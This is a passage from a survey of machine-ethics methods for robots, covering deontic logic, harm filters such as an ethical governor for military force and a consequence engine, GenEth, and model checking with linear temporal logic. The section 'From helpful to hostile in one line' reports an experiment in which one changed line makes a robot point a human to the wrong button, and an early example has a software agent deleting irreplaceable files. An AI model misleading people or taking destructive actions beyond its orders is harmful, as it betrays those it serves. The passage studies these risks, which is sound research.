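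A proof also depends on the facts that go into it. The robot in *The Naked Sun* that serves poisoned milk could have a flawless proof that serving milk is permissible. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) makes obligations depend on what the agent believes, which helps in deciding whether to blame the robot but doesn't protect the drinker. Adding sensors brings a different problem, because their reports may disagree. *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) considers robots that send their findings to an "adjudicator", which has to settle conflicts between the findings before it can solve the ethical problem. This step is essential in classical logic, where a contradiction makes everything provable. If one sensor reports that the patient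 is breathing and another that she isn't, requiring the robot to prove that an action is permissible no longer rules anything out.

The hardest objection concerns what happens after somebody breaks a rule. Bringsjord and colleagues admitted that their method did not cover this. It keeps robots to permissible actions when everyone else behaves, but people will fail in their duties even if robots don't, and Chisholm's paradox then arises. In 2024, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested one contrary-to-duty obligation on their drone. The drone ought to move to a checkpoint, but if the wind pushes it north instead, it ought to return to the start and try again. They forced the drone north in the model and confirmed that it then had the second duty. This works for breaches that the designers anticipate and can describe.

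For other breaches, Horty's logic doesn't even guarantee that the original duty survives. Suppose a robot ought to see to it that a patient eventually gets her medicine, fails to do so now, and could still do so at the next moment. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas showed in 2021 that the robot may not have the same duty at the next moment, though most people would expect it to. After a bad choice, the robot faces a new set of actions with new values. If the best of these leaves the medicine undelivered, the duty to deliver it lapses because the robot failed to do it the first time.

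## Filtering actions by the harm they would cause

An action filter is a program between the part of a robot that proposes actions and the motors that carry them out. It checks whether each proposed action would cause harm, and blocks or replaces those that would. Bringsjord and colleagues could write the First Law as a formula and leave the predicate "Injurious" undefined, but a filter needs a definition of harm because it has to evaluate every action before the robot moves.

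To filter a robot's actions, researchers have defined harm as a forbidden change to the world, as a breach of conditions taken from law, and as a bad result in a simulation. Others have asked ethicists to judge particular cases and had a program work out a principle that fits their judgments.

### Harm as a forbidden change

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) begins with two machines that do damage while carrying out orders. A construction robot repairs a pothole but leaves its steamroller, spilt oil and lumps of tar on the road in heavy traffic. A "softbot", a robot made only of software, is told to bring disk use below 90% and deletes irreplaceable documents that nobody has backed up.

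One remedy would be to give the agent a numerical score for every possible state of the world, but it might then have to compare every possible plan to find the best one. Proving each action harmless in a general logic of time would also take too long. Weld and Etzioni instead let the user list conditions that the agent must not spoil. The one for the disk is:

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(*f*) ∨ isa(*f*, file))

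Here ∨ means "or" and *f* stands for any file. The condition holds for a file if it has a copy on tape or still exists, so the agent can violate the condition only by deleting a file that has no copy.

The formal definition compares the world before the plan starts, *W*₀, with the world after each action, *W*ⱼ. A plan of *n* actions satisfies dont-disturb(*C*) if the following is true for every *j* from 1 to *n*, and for every way of filling in the variables in *C*:

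if *C* holds in *W*₀, then *C* holds in *W*ⱼ.

Because of the "if", only new violations count. Suppose *C* requires that nobody else can read the files of a user called Gore, and one of those files is already readable. The agent needn't protect that file, but it may not expose any of the others. If the rule were that *C* must always hold, it would be broken before the agent did anything, and two such rules could contradict each other. Dont-disturb constraints never conflict, because a plan with no actions satisfies all of them. Even "the door is open" and "the door is shut" can both be on the list, and together they forbid the agent to open or shut the door.

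Before the planner adds an action to a plan, it compares each effect of the action with each constraint and computes when the effect would break the constraint. Deleting a document called paper.tex would break the constraint above if paper.tex is not on tape. The planner then tries four repairs:

1. **Disavow.** If the effect was already true at the start, the action changes nothing. This doesn't help here, because paper.tex exists.
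2. **Confront.** Some effects occur only under a condition, and the planner can make that condition false. A command that empties a folder, for example, would spare paper.tex if the agent moved it out first. The plain delete command has no such condition.
3. **Evade.** The planner can satisfy the constraint in another way. It copies paper.tex to tape and then deletes it.
4. **Refuse.** The planner drops the action and looks for another way to free some space.

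The agent must therefore back up the document or leave it alone. If it cannot safely free enough space, it disobeys the order.

Other changes matter only if they last. An agent that searches old mail may have to uncompress some files, which is fine if it compresses them again afterwards. For these cases Weld and Etzioni defined restore(*C*), which compares *W*₀ only with the final world and doesn't apply if the order itself requires the change. Dont-disturb therefore ranks strictly above orders, and orders rank strictly above restore. The planner first finds a safe plan, then adds steps to clean up, leaving out any cleanup it can't manage. It doesn't go back to look for a tidier plan, so it can leave a mess that a different plan would have avoided.

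Each check is fast, since the time grows only with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. But the guarantee holds only if the agent has complete and correct information about the initial world, nothing else changes that world, and the agent's actions have exactly the effects in their descriptions. These strong assumptions are nearly reasonable for a disk. In a hospital corridor, somebody may step in front of a trolley that the robot has just set rolling, and no list of the effects of "push the trolley" would cover that. Whoever writes the constraints also defines harm, so the robot may shut a drawer on someone's fingers if no constraint covers them.

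### A governor for the use of force

In 2009 Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, roboticists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, described an "ethical governor" that checks every use of force a military robot's controller proposes against the laws of war and the orders for the mission. They named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. Dennis and Fisher write in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) that it is usually credited as the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine.

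The governor stores each constraint as a record with seven fields. One is a classification that the program uses for sorting. A constraint that protects cultural property fills in the other six like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Active | Yes |
| Short description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | Nobody may attack cultural property, including buildings for religion, art or science |
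| Logical form | The robot has identified the target AND the target is near a cultural landmark |

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, set out the order of the tests that a proposal has to pass:

1. The robot has identified the target with enough certainty.
2. Every active prohibition comes out false. A prohibition describes a forbidden situation, so a single true one is enough to block the proposal.
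3. At least one active obligation comes out true. An obligation describes a situation in which the orders for the mission require force.
4. The expected harm to bystanders is in proportion to the military need.

If the proposal fails, the governor withholds force and reports which constraint the proposal violated, so that the robot or its operator can make a new plan. In one simulated test, an aircraft's controller proposed to attack soldiers at a funeral. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition in the table applied and the governor blocked the attack.

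In standard deontic logic, whatever is not forbidden is permitted. The governor is stricter because it also blocks force that no rule requires. This is a sensible default for a weapon but would be a poor one for a nursing robot, which does many useful things that no rule requires.

The design diagram labels the component that applies the constraints "Deontic Logic", but the prototype used propositional logic, which only joins true-or-false statements with words like "and", "or" and "not". "Prohibition" and "obligation" are entries in the type field that specify whether a condition must be false or true. The program never derives one duty from another, so it can't run into Chisholm's contradiction. It also can't work out what the robot ought to do after breaking a rule. Arkin and colleagues later wrote that first-order logic was enough for the laws of war, which are fairly clear about what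 they require and forbid, and that deontic logic would suit healthcare better.

The first test uses a perception threshold. The robot's perception system classifies each relevant thing it detects, for example as a combatant or non-combatant, and assigns a degree of certainty to that classification. People set a threshold for each class before the mission. If the certainty about a target is below the threshold, the robot may gather more evidence but may not use force.

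A high certainty threshold for recording a fact is cautious only when that fact would permit force. Suppose a robot is 70% sure that a building is a hospital but must be 90% sure to record it as one (the numbers are invented). It records no hospital, so the prohibition on attacking hospitals isn't triggered, and the proposed attack goes on to the next test. Thresholds for recording protected things should therefore be low.

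Arkin and colleagues assumed that accurate target identification was possible, though they admitted that in most situations it was beyond the state of the art. The prototype ran only in simulation, and Dennis and Fisher point out that the scenarios supplied the necessary information in advance. The tests show that the governor applies its rules correctly when given correct facts.

Arkin and his colleague Jaeeun Shim later adapted the design for healthcare. Their governor monitors a person with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver. The disease can stiffen the face, so the caregiver may miss or misread the patient's feelings. If the governor detects signs of trouble, such as raised voices, it has the robot step in with a remark or a gesture.

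A more recent governor replaces the legal conditions with a learned estimate of harm. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, trained a small language model on descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable actions. It reads a description of a robot arm's task and estimates the probability *p* that the task is unsafe. The governor then computes a risk score:

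risk = 0.6*p* + 0.2(1 − *m*) + 0.2*v*

Here *m* is the higher of the model's two answer probabilities, and *v* is their variance. If the score reaches a threshold, the arm moves to a safe pose. The model classified about 73% of its test cases correctly, but it labelled 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable ones as acceptable. It also assesses only the wording of the task, so "put the cup on the table" would get the same score whether or not somebody's hand was in the way. The evaluation used simulated tasks.

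### Simulating what happens next

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a robot with a "consequence engine", a simulator that models the robot, the people or other robots nearby, and any hazards. It simulates each action the robot could take next and estimates how dangerous the result would be for everybody, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

Suppose that a person is walking towards a hole, and the robot is close enough to get in the way. The engine might produce these values:

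| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead and to the left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Go ahead and to the right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the one least dangerous for the person. In the table, it goes to the right and bumps into her at low speed, the only way to keep her out of the hole. Because the numbers reflect how severe each injury is, the rule also settles the case in "Robbie", where a robot has to hurt a girl slightly to save her from a tractor. The rule covers both halves of the First Law and, in a way, the Third, but it doesn't take orders into account.

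The researchers tested it on e-pucks, small wheeled robots. Robot A (for Asimov) had the consequence engine. Robot H played the human and drove straight ahead, swerving only to avoid collisions. The hole was a virtual square, 60 centimetres on each side, in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres. A tracking system gave A the positions of the hole and H, while H had no information about the hole. A used its own infrared sensors only to avoid obstacles at short range.

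The engine ran on a laptop and started again every half-second. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it could simulate 10 seconds of movement for each of 30 actions. Most of these actions were to drive to a point on a grid around the hole and the goal. The researchers scored each action by adding a pull towards A's goal to a stronger pull towards any robot in danger, and then accounting for the predicted danger to each robot.

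When A was alone, it steered round the hole and reached its goal every time. In every run where H was heading for the hole, A left its route, drove towards H until H swerved away, and then went on to its goal. Researchers later proved properties of a version of this engine, using the methods described in the section on linear temporal logic.

### Two people and one robot

In the last trial, the researchers added a second stand-in for a human, H2, at the same distance from the hole as H. Over 33 runs, A saved one of the two 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. It saved at least one in 58% of the runs, although Winfield (2014) wrote in a blog post that there was clearly time to rescue one.

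The videos showed A dithering. It started towards one robot, almost immediately turned towards the other, and lost so much time that it reached neither. The engine has no memory, so it compared the two rescues afresh every half-second. Because they were almost equally urgent, a small movement could change which one it chose. A did as well as it did because of noise. The robots never started at exactly the same place and moment, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one of them first, and A was on its way before the other also appeared to be in danger.

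The restarts also made A reliable at intercepting H when there was only one robot to save. The engine assumed that H would keep moving in a straight line at the same speed, which real robots don't quite do, and new predictions after each restart corrected the error as A got closer.

This is the deadlock that Clarke had found in Asimov's fiction, and it resembles Speedy's circling in "Runaround", except that here both pulls come from the First Law. Winfield and colleagues decided against adding a rule for choosing between H and H2 because they thought ethicists should make such a rule. This seems too cautious. Deciding whether to save a child before an adult is an ethical question, but A could have picked a robot at random and kept going. Since it never failed with one robot in danger, it would probably have saved at least one in nearly every run. A reader of Winfield's blog pointed out that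 Asimov had already proposed this in *The Robots of Dawn*, where modern robots choose at random between equal harms and then stick to the choice.

### From helpful to hostile in one line

A robot that can predict what will hurt people can also use the prediction to hurt them. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* demonstrated this with two Nao humanoids in a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. The robot knew which of two "buttons" on the arena floor was the right one, but the Nao playing the human didn't.

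About once a second, the robot considered five actions: doing nothing, going to either button, or pointing to either button. It predicted where it and the human would end up after each, on the assumption that the human would follow its advice. It then computed a desirability *q* for each of them:

*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

Here *d* is the final distance in metres from the wrong button. The value is about 0.08 for someone standing on the wrong button and almost 1 for someone a metre away. The robot carried out the action with the highest total, as long as the highest and lowest totals differed by more than 0.2.

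A single line of code determined the total. When that line used the human's *q*, the robot waved and pointed if the human was heading for the wrong button, and otherwise left the human alone. When it used the robot's own *q*, the robot went to the right button itself and got in the human's way. When it used the negative of the human's *q*, the robot pointed to the wrong button if the human was heading for the right one, and did nothing if the human was already heading for the wrong one.

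Vanderelst and Winfield concluded that the risk of tampering raised serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. A dishonest manufacturer, a careless user or a hacker might change the robot's rules, and a hacker could reach a whole fleet at once. Encrypting the rules or having a secure server confirm them would help, but they doubted this would stop determined attackers. The design for the Georgia Tech governor included a simpler precaution, requiring two keys for any change to the constraints from the laws of war.

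The experiment shows how easy the change is once somebody has access to the code, but it gives less support to the conclusion about cars. A driverless car has to predict where pedestrians will go even if its designers never mention ethics, and someone who can rewrite its software can already use those predictions to harm pedestrians. Vanderelst and Winfield replied that explicit ethics concentrates a robot's behaviour in a few rules, which makes the robot an easier target. That is a good reason to protect those rules, but leaving them out would also remove the robot's ability to rescue anyone.

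### Learning a principle from ethicists

In all of these systems except the 2026 governor, engineers decided how to weigh one harm against another. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson wanted ethicists to do it. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that asks an ethicist for verdicts on particular cases and searches for a principle that fits them all. The Andersons had shown earlier that a fixed weight for each duty can't capture how duties interact, which is a problem for any robot that adds up the considerations for and against an action.

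Their main example is a car that can take control from its driver. The ethicist scores each action on how far it satisfies or violates each duty. The first two cases involve duties to prevent collisions, to stay in lane and to respect the driver's autonomy, and the scores are listed in that order.

| Case | Take control | Leave the driver alone | Verdict | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The driver changes to a clear lane to avoid an object | (1, −1, −1) | (1, −1, 1) | Leave alone | (0, 0, 2) |
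| The driver weaves in and out of the lane for no visible reason | (1, 1, −1) | (1, −1, 1) | Take control | (0, 2, −2) |

The last column gives the scores of the better action minus those of the worse one. A principle is a set of minimum values for these differences. GenEth starts with minimums so low that every action counts as preferable to every other. It then raises them until each verdict meets the minimums and its reverse does not. If one set can't do this for every verdict, GenEth adds another as an alternative. After these two cases, an action is preferable if it is at most one point worse on staying in lane and at most one point worse on autonomy, or if it is at least one point better on staying in lane.

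If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth reports a contradiction. The ethicist then has to name a duty that distinguishes them or use a wider range of scores. This makes people state differences they might otherwise only have sensed.

The principle that GenEth found after six cases has five alternative clauses. One requires only that an action be better at staying in lane, and another requires only that it be better at preventing imminent harm to people. Suppose the driver hasn't noticed a pedestrian ahead and the next lane is clear. Leaving the driver alone is better for staying in lane, and taking control is better for the pedestrian, so by this principle each action is preferable to the other. The Andersons acknowledged that six cases were too few and expected further cases to refine the principle, but nothing in the program would reveal this contradiction until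 someone entered a case like this one.

Five ethicists tested GenEth by answering 28 multiple-choice questions about reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and driving. They agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. This overstates the agreement, because 60% of the questions came from the training cases and one of the ethicists had worked on the project and agreed every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. On every question, a majority of the five agreed with the program.

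By 2010, the Andersons had already put a learned principle on a physical Nao robot, which they described in *Robot Be Good* in Scientific American. The robot could find a patient, walk over with the medication, give a spoken reminder and email an overseer. It weighed the good the medicine would do, the harm of missing it, and the patient's right to refuse. Under the principle, it challenged a refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or seriously neglect the patient's welfare. A doctor entered the greatest possible harm and benefit and how long each would take to occur or disappear. The robot used these figures and the time elapsed to calculate when to remind the patient again and when to notify the overseer.

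A later version chose among six actions by comparing them on seven duties. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) gives the scores at one moment when the robot chose to remind the patient. Reminding scored +1 for honouring commitments and −1 for keeping the robot ready for use, while charging the battery scored the reverse. The two actions tied on the other five duties, so choosing between them meant weighing the commitment against the robot's readiness. Notifying the overseer scored −2 on respect for the patient's autonomy, and looking for a new task was the only action with a positive score for doing the patient good. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018) reports both simulated and physical versions.

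Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023), in *Designing robots that do no harm*, generally supported this approach but worried about which cases robots would learn from. A health worker may sometimes be right to challenge a patient whose decision isn't fully autonomous. A robot that learns from such cases might start judging whether patients are autonomous, which people may not want robots to do at all.

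### Standing by while someone gets hurt

Under Weld and Etzioni's definition, a robot can stand idle while a patient walks towards an open stairwell, since a plan with no actions never breaks a constraint. They considered making agents "vigilant" by adding a name to each constraint, such as "Sam" or "everyone", so that the agent would also try to stop those people from breaking it. But the agent wouldn't know what Sam was trying to do, and might tidy up while Sam was still working. They also expected people to find vigilance extremely annoying, and feared that an agent might neglect its work to keep watch for danger.

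The military governor wouldn't help the patient either, because it examines only actions the controller proposes, and here the controller has proposed none. Its obligations can permit a proposed action but can't start one. The version for Parkinson's disease can act without a proposal because it monitors people instead of a robot's proposed actions.

The consequence engine handles the First Law's "through inaction" clause best. It simulates standing still as one of the robot's possible actions, and in the table above that action gets a 10 for the person, the same as driving straight ahead. The engine also avoids a weakness of Horty's logic, in which a robot that can't guarantee a rescue has no duty to attempt one. With the engine, the robot only needs to predict that trying would leave the person in less danger. GenEth can also cover inaction if the ethicist supplies suitable cases, since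 it treats "leave the driver alone" as an action with its own scores.

Even so, the engine can choose a rescue only if one is among the actions it is given. The team explained on Robohub that the engine doesn't control the robot, and only inhibits actions that it evaluates as bad. The e-puck could save H because its list of actions covered a grid of destinations, some of which lay in H's path. Dennis and Fisher point out that the later Nao version considered only a few options, which the ordinary controller had to generate, so some of the ethics was already in the controller. If the controller never generates the option of blocking the stairwell, the engine will pick the least bad of the other actions.

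A duty to rescue also needs limits. Hutler and colleagues argued that designers have to define a robot's "sphere of responsibility". A care robot that can't climb stairs isn't responsible for preventing a fall on the floor above, but it may be responsible for calling an ambulance. They also noted that inaction can cause harm directly once a robot has taken on a task, as when a surgical robot leaves a sponge inside a patient. The e-puck's sphere was its arena and the next ten seconds. Harm that builds up over many small actions would fall outside it. *Mechanical Conscience* proposes tracking such harm by keeping a running total of how far a machine has deviated from acceptable behaviour.

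The filters need very different information from perception. Weld and Etzioni's planner needs a complete inventory of whatever its constraints mention, which is possible for a computer's own disk but not for a robot in a ward. The governor needs a classification of what its sensors detect and a measure of how certain that classification is. The consequence engine needs the position and heading of everybody nearby, the location of every hazard and a good guess about what people will do next. It may also need information about who they are. Hutler and colleagues describe danger as a relation between a feature of an object and a person's vulnerability to it, so a small bead on the floor is a hazard for a toddler but hardly one for an adult.

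Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two earlier projects that had given physical robots even limited moral principles: their laboratory's e-pucks and the Andersons' Nao. The Nao gets the middle grade because it used its own sensors to find the patient and hear the answer, although a doctor had to tell it how much harm a missed dose would do. The e-puck came closer to obeying the whole First Law, but it falls short of that grade because an external tracking system located H and the researchers told the robot where the hole was.

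## Linear temporal logic: rules about sequences, and proofs that a program keeps them

Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses statements about the order of events, such as "the robot never moves while its door is open" or "the robot eventually answers every call". The Israeli computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. The e-puck with the consequence engine rescued a lone robot in every trial, but trials cover only the situations that somebody sets up. With LTL, engineers can state a rule about everything a program might do and use a model checker to search for behavior that breaks it.

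### Four operators and three rules

An LTL formula describes a run, which is an endless sequence of states. Each state records which predicates are true at that moment. LTL adds four operators to the usual "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". At any given state in a run:

- **Always:** □*p* is true if *p* holds now and in every later state.
- **Eventually:** ◇*p* is true if *p* holds now or in some later state.
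- **Next:** ○*p* is true if *p* holds in the next state.
- **Until:** *p* U *q* is true if *q* holds now or in some later state, and *p* holds in every state before that.

Here are three rules for a robot that delivers medicine in a hospital:

1. □(person close → slow). Whenever a person is close, the robot moves slowly.
2. □(loaded → ◇delivered). Whenever the robot is carrying medicine, it eventually delivers it.
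3. □(bump → ○(stopped U reset)). After a bump, the robot stays still from the next step until somebody resets it, and somebody does reset it.

The speed rule is a safety rule, which requires that something bad never happens. If the robot breaks it, a recording that ends at that moment is enough to prove the violation. The delivery rule is a liveness rule, which requires that something good eventually happens. No finite recording can prove that the robot has broken it, since the robot might still deliver the medicine later. The bump rule combines the two. A useful specification needs some liveness rules because a robot that never leaves its dock can keep any number of safety rules, just as an empty plan satisfied all of Weld and Etzioni's constraints.

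The ban on injuring people in Asimov's First Law is a safety rule, □¬injures. The inaction clause translates imperfectly into a liveness rule, □(person in danger → ◇person safe). This formula sets no deadline, so a rescue a year later would satisfy it, though signal temporal logic can add deadlines. It also counts harm that the robot could not have prevented as a violation. Whether a robot allowed harm through inaction depends on what would have happened if it had acted, but an LTL formula is true or false of a single run, regardless of what happens in other possible runs.

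LTL avoids Chisholm's paradox because it has no operator for "ought". An engineer can write □¬late and □(late → ◇apologise) without contradiction. But a late robot breaks the combined specification whether or not it apologises, so the engineer has to check the two rules separately to distinguish these cases.

### Model checking a robot with five states

Suppose the delivery robot has these five states:

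| State | What is happening | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| A | In the dock, empty | A, B |
| B | In the dock, loaded | C |
| C | Moving along the corridor, loaded | D, E |
| D | Stopped because a person is in the way, loaded | C, D |
| E | At the bedside, medicine delivered | A |

A model checker can test the delivery rule, □(loaded → ◇delivered), as follows:

1. It negates the rule. A run breaks the rule if the robot is loaded at some point and never delivers from then on.
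2. It builds a small "watcher" that recognises such runs. The watcher starts switched off and may switch on in any state where the robot is loaded. If the robot delivers while the watcher is on, the checker abandons that line of search.
3. It explores every reachable combination of a robot state and a watcher setting. There are eight: all five states with the watcher off, and B, C and D with it on.
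4. It looks for a loop in which the watcher stays on. An endless run through a finite number of combinations has to repeat itself, so if the rule can fail, such a loop exists.

The checker finds one and returns the counterexample A, B, C, D, D, D and so on for ever, in which somebody stands in the corridor and never moves.

Since people do move, the engineer might add the assumption □◇¬person, which means that the way is clear again and again. The checker then returns the counterexample A, B, C, D, C, D, C, D and so on, in which people keep stepping aside and stepping back. The rule holds under the stronger assumption ◇□¬person, which means that from some moment on nobody gets in the way again, but this is unlikely to hold in a hospital. It would be better to change the robot, for example by having it call a nurse after three failed attempts.

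Real systems have far more states. Thirty yes-or-no predicates allow over a billion combinations, so checkers generally build them as they go instead of listing them all first. Fisher and Dennis, in *Verifiable Autonomy*, describe a variant that checks the program itself instead of a model of it. The tool Java PathFinder runs the program, records every choice it makes, then backs up and tries the other choices. This is slower, but it removes the risk that the model differs from the program. Its extension AJPF handles agent programs, which store beliefs, goals and plans explicitly. AJPF adds an operator B to LTL, where B*p* means that *p* is among the program's stored beliefs.

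### The least bad plan for a pilotless aircraft

Fisher and Dennis used these tools on a program with 36 plans that flew a simulated pilotless aircraft. They checked the program against the Rules of the Air, which human pilots follow. One rule requires aircraft near an aerodrome to turn left unless told otherwise, and another requires two aircraft that meet head-on to turn right. These rules can conflict when aircraft meet head-on near an aerodrome, and a good pilot will also break the rules to save a life.

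Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013), gave an agent program a way to choose a route when its normal plans fail. The program follows those plans, which obey the Rules of the Air, until none of them applies or the ones it has tried have failed. It then asks a planner for new routes, and the planner labels each route with the principles it might violate. The principles are ranked by how grave it is to violate them. The program prefers the route whose gravest violation has the lower rank. If two routes tie, it prefers the one with fewer violations of that rank, and if they still tie, it compares them at the next rank down. It therefore prefers any number of minor violations to a single graver one.

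In one case the aircraft is low on fuel and has no safe place to land:

| Landing site | Principles at risk, with ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), rule on minimum height (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people | People (5), rule on minimum height (2) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), rule on minimum height (2) |

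The program rejects the field with people because of its rank 5. The other two sites tie at rank 4, but the one with power lines is worse at rank 3, so the program chooses to land on the road. In another case, the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. It can go straight into another aircraft with people aboard, turn right towards a member of staff, or turn left over the runway lights. The program chooses to turn left.

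The proof concerned a third case, in which another aircraft approaches head-on. The program turns right, as the rules require, but the intruder keeps coming. It then turns left, which breaks a rule, and when the intruder matches that turn too, it returns to base. The researchers let the intruder appear or disappear at any moment. For each of the four principles at stake, they proved that if the chosen plan violates it, every plan not yet tried violates that principle or one at least as grave. Each proof took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states.

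The same team developed the idea in *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems* (2016). *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* summarises a principle in that paper as meaning that the agent considers it unethical "to allow or cause" the opposite, which includes inaction. The policy ranked harm to people as worst, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. A model checker went through every combination of four possible landing sites and confirmed, for instance, that the aircraft would land on a road only if no empty field was available.

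The 2013 proof takes the planner's labels as given. The researchers wrote a stand-in planner by hand for each case, so the labels were always right. A real planner might label a road as empty when a cyclist was on it, and the aircraft would still choose the plan that was least bad according to the labels.

### The Three Laws in three formulas

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) applied model checking to the consequence engine, which simulates a robot's possible actions and picks the least harmful. Model checking requires a finite number of states, so they rewrote the engine and replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid that had a hole in the middle. The robot could reach any square in one step. At each step, each of two people had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

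They proved that the robot always reached its goal. They could not prove that nobody fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. For each person, they did prove that if the robot believes the person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that the person has fallen in.

This held for both people, even though the robot can't rescue two at once, because of a quirk of the grid. The robot's first move always took it to the same far corner, and whenever both people were in danger, the hole blocked its path to the second person. A probabilistic model checker calculated that the first person never fell in, while the second did with a probability of about 72%. The physical e-pucks had behaved quite differently, so the results were correct for the grid but didn't show how the robots would behave in the arena.

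The researchers therefore checked the engine without an arena. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could lead to any mixture of four outcomes: a person in the hole, the robot in the hole, a person in a collision, and the robot in a collision. Across all 65,536 combinations, the checker confirmed that the engine chose an action that put a person in the hole only if every other action did so. But the engine evaluated only one action ahead, so it could still lead the robot into a situation where every remaining choice was bad.

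In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), Bremner, Dennis and colleagues did the same for a program that ran on a Nao robot. The earlier engines on physical robots had combined their predictions into a single score. Arbitrary numbers give a model checker a huge or infinite number of states to explore, so the researchers used a strict ranking instead. Model checking thus suits the strict ranking in Asimov's wording of the Laws better than the weighing of one Law against another in Speedy's brain.

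The program compares its options in pairs. Write *H*(1,2) if option 1 keeps the person safer than option 2 does, *G*(1,2) if it brings the robot closer to where someone ordered it to go, and *R*(1,2) if it keeps the robot safer. With small changes of notation, the Laws become:

- **First Law:** □(chosen(1) → ¬*H*(2,1)). The robot never chooses an option if the other would keep the person safer.
- **Second Law:** □((chosen(1) ∧ *G*(2,1)) → *H*(1,2)). It chooses the less obedient option only if that keeps the person safer.
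- **Third Law:** □((chosen(1) ∧ *R*(2,1)) → (*H*(1,2) ∨ *G*(1,2))). It chooses the option more dangerous to itself only for the person's safety or to obey.

These formulas include the ranking, which Bringsjord and colleagues' formula for the First Law left out. They also cover inaction, because carrying on as before is one of the options, and a robot that does so when it could have kept the person safer breaks the First Law. LTL can't compare what the robot does with what it could have done, so the predicates *H*, *G* and *R* contain that comparison, and the only temporal operator in the formulas is "always". The formulas reduce "injure" to a distance, so two options tie under the First Law if both keep the person at least 1.5 metres from any object labelled dangerous.

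With two options, each proof covered 1,192 states and took 43 to 52 seconds. With three, the researchers gave up after a week. They had allowed any combination of comparison results, including circles, where option 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1. A circle leaves no best option, so the program chooses nothing. The checker quickly found this problem when the researchers tried to prove that the robot eventually chooses. They then assumed that circles never occur, and gave an informal argument that distances can't produce them. With this assumption, all the proofs succeeded. Those for the Three Laws each covered 1,708,076 states and took between 64 and 76 hours.

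In the physical trials, a second Nao played the person. When this "person" ordered the robot to go to a dangerous object and then walked towards the object too, the robot first blocked the person's path and then obeyed the order. The robot had five options in the rescue trials, but the proofs cover only three. The result probably extends to five, because every comparison is between two options, but nobody has proved this. The proofs also leave out the simulator, which assumed that people walk in a straight line towards an object, and the overhead cameras that tracked both robots.

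### A home robot and its doorbell

Care-O-bot is a commercially available robot "butler" with an arm and a tray. The University of Hertfordshire keeps one in an ordinary suburban house with more than 50 sensors, which detect events such as the fridge being open or somebody sitting on the sofa. The robot follows a database of 31 default rules that the university uses in experiments with people. For example, if the fridge has been open for more than 30 seconds and the robot has not yet mentioned it, the robot goes to the living room and says "The fridge door is open!" Each rule has a priority from 0 to 90, and a higher-priority rule can interrupt some of the others.

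In *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification* (2015), Webster, Dixon and colleagues proved four properties of a model of these rules. One resembles Asimov's Second Law: if the robot believes the resident has told it to go to the kitchen, it will eventually believe it is there. The researchers then made the modeled resident more realistic, using a log of someone who had lived in the house for four and a half days. The model grew from about 300,000 states to more than four million, and all four properties still held.

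Dixon, Webster and colleagues, in *The fridge door is open*, modelled the same rules in another way and got a different answer. An earlier version of Webster's model had assumed that the doorbell never rang, and it left out priorities and interruptions. The new model included both, and any sensor could change at any moment. It had only 130,593 states, and each check took 6 to 12 seconds. None of the properties proved in the earlier version held in the new one. The robot might never reach the kitchen, because more important rules could keep taking over. It might also not report the open fridge, because answering the door has a higher priority. Once the robot had started on the fridge rule, it was certain to finish, because no other rule can interrupt that one.

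The researchers expected these failures, and some are less alarming than they sound, because a counterexample to a liveness rule may depend on a doorbell that rings forever. But the fridge rule also switches off the robot's goals of going to the sofa, the table and the charger, so an order to go to the sofa could be lost permanently, which a resident would reasonably call disobedience.

The wording of a property also matters. Webster and colleagues started from the requirement that the robot remind the resident to take medicine at 5 p.m. They proved that, when it is 5 p.m., the robot will eventually believe that the medicine is due. A robot could satisfy this property without ever reminding the resident. They also assumed that every sensor was accurate.

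LTL gets the middle grade for use on real robots because Care-O-bot ran its rules in a real house and used the sensors there to decide when they applied. The researchers used the LTL formulas only to check those rules and did not run the formulas on the robot.

### Building a controller from the formula

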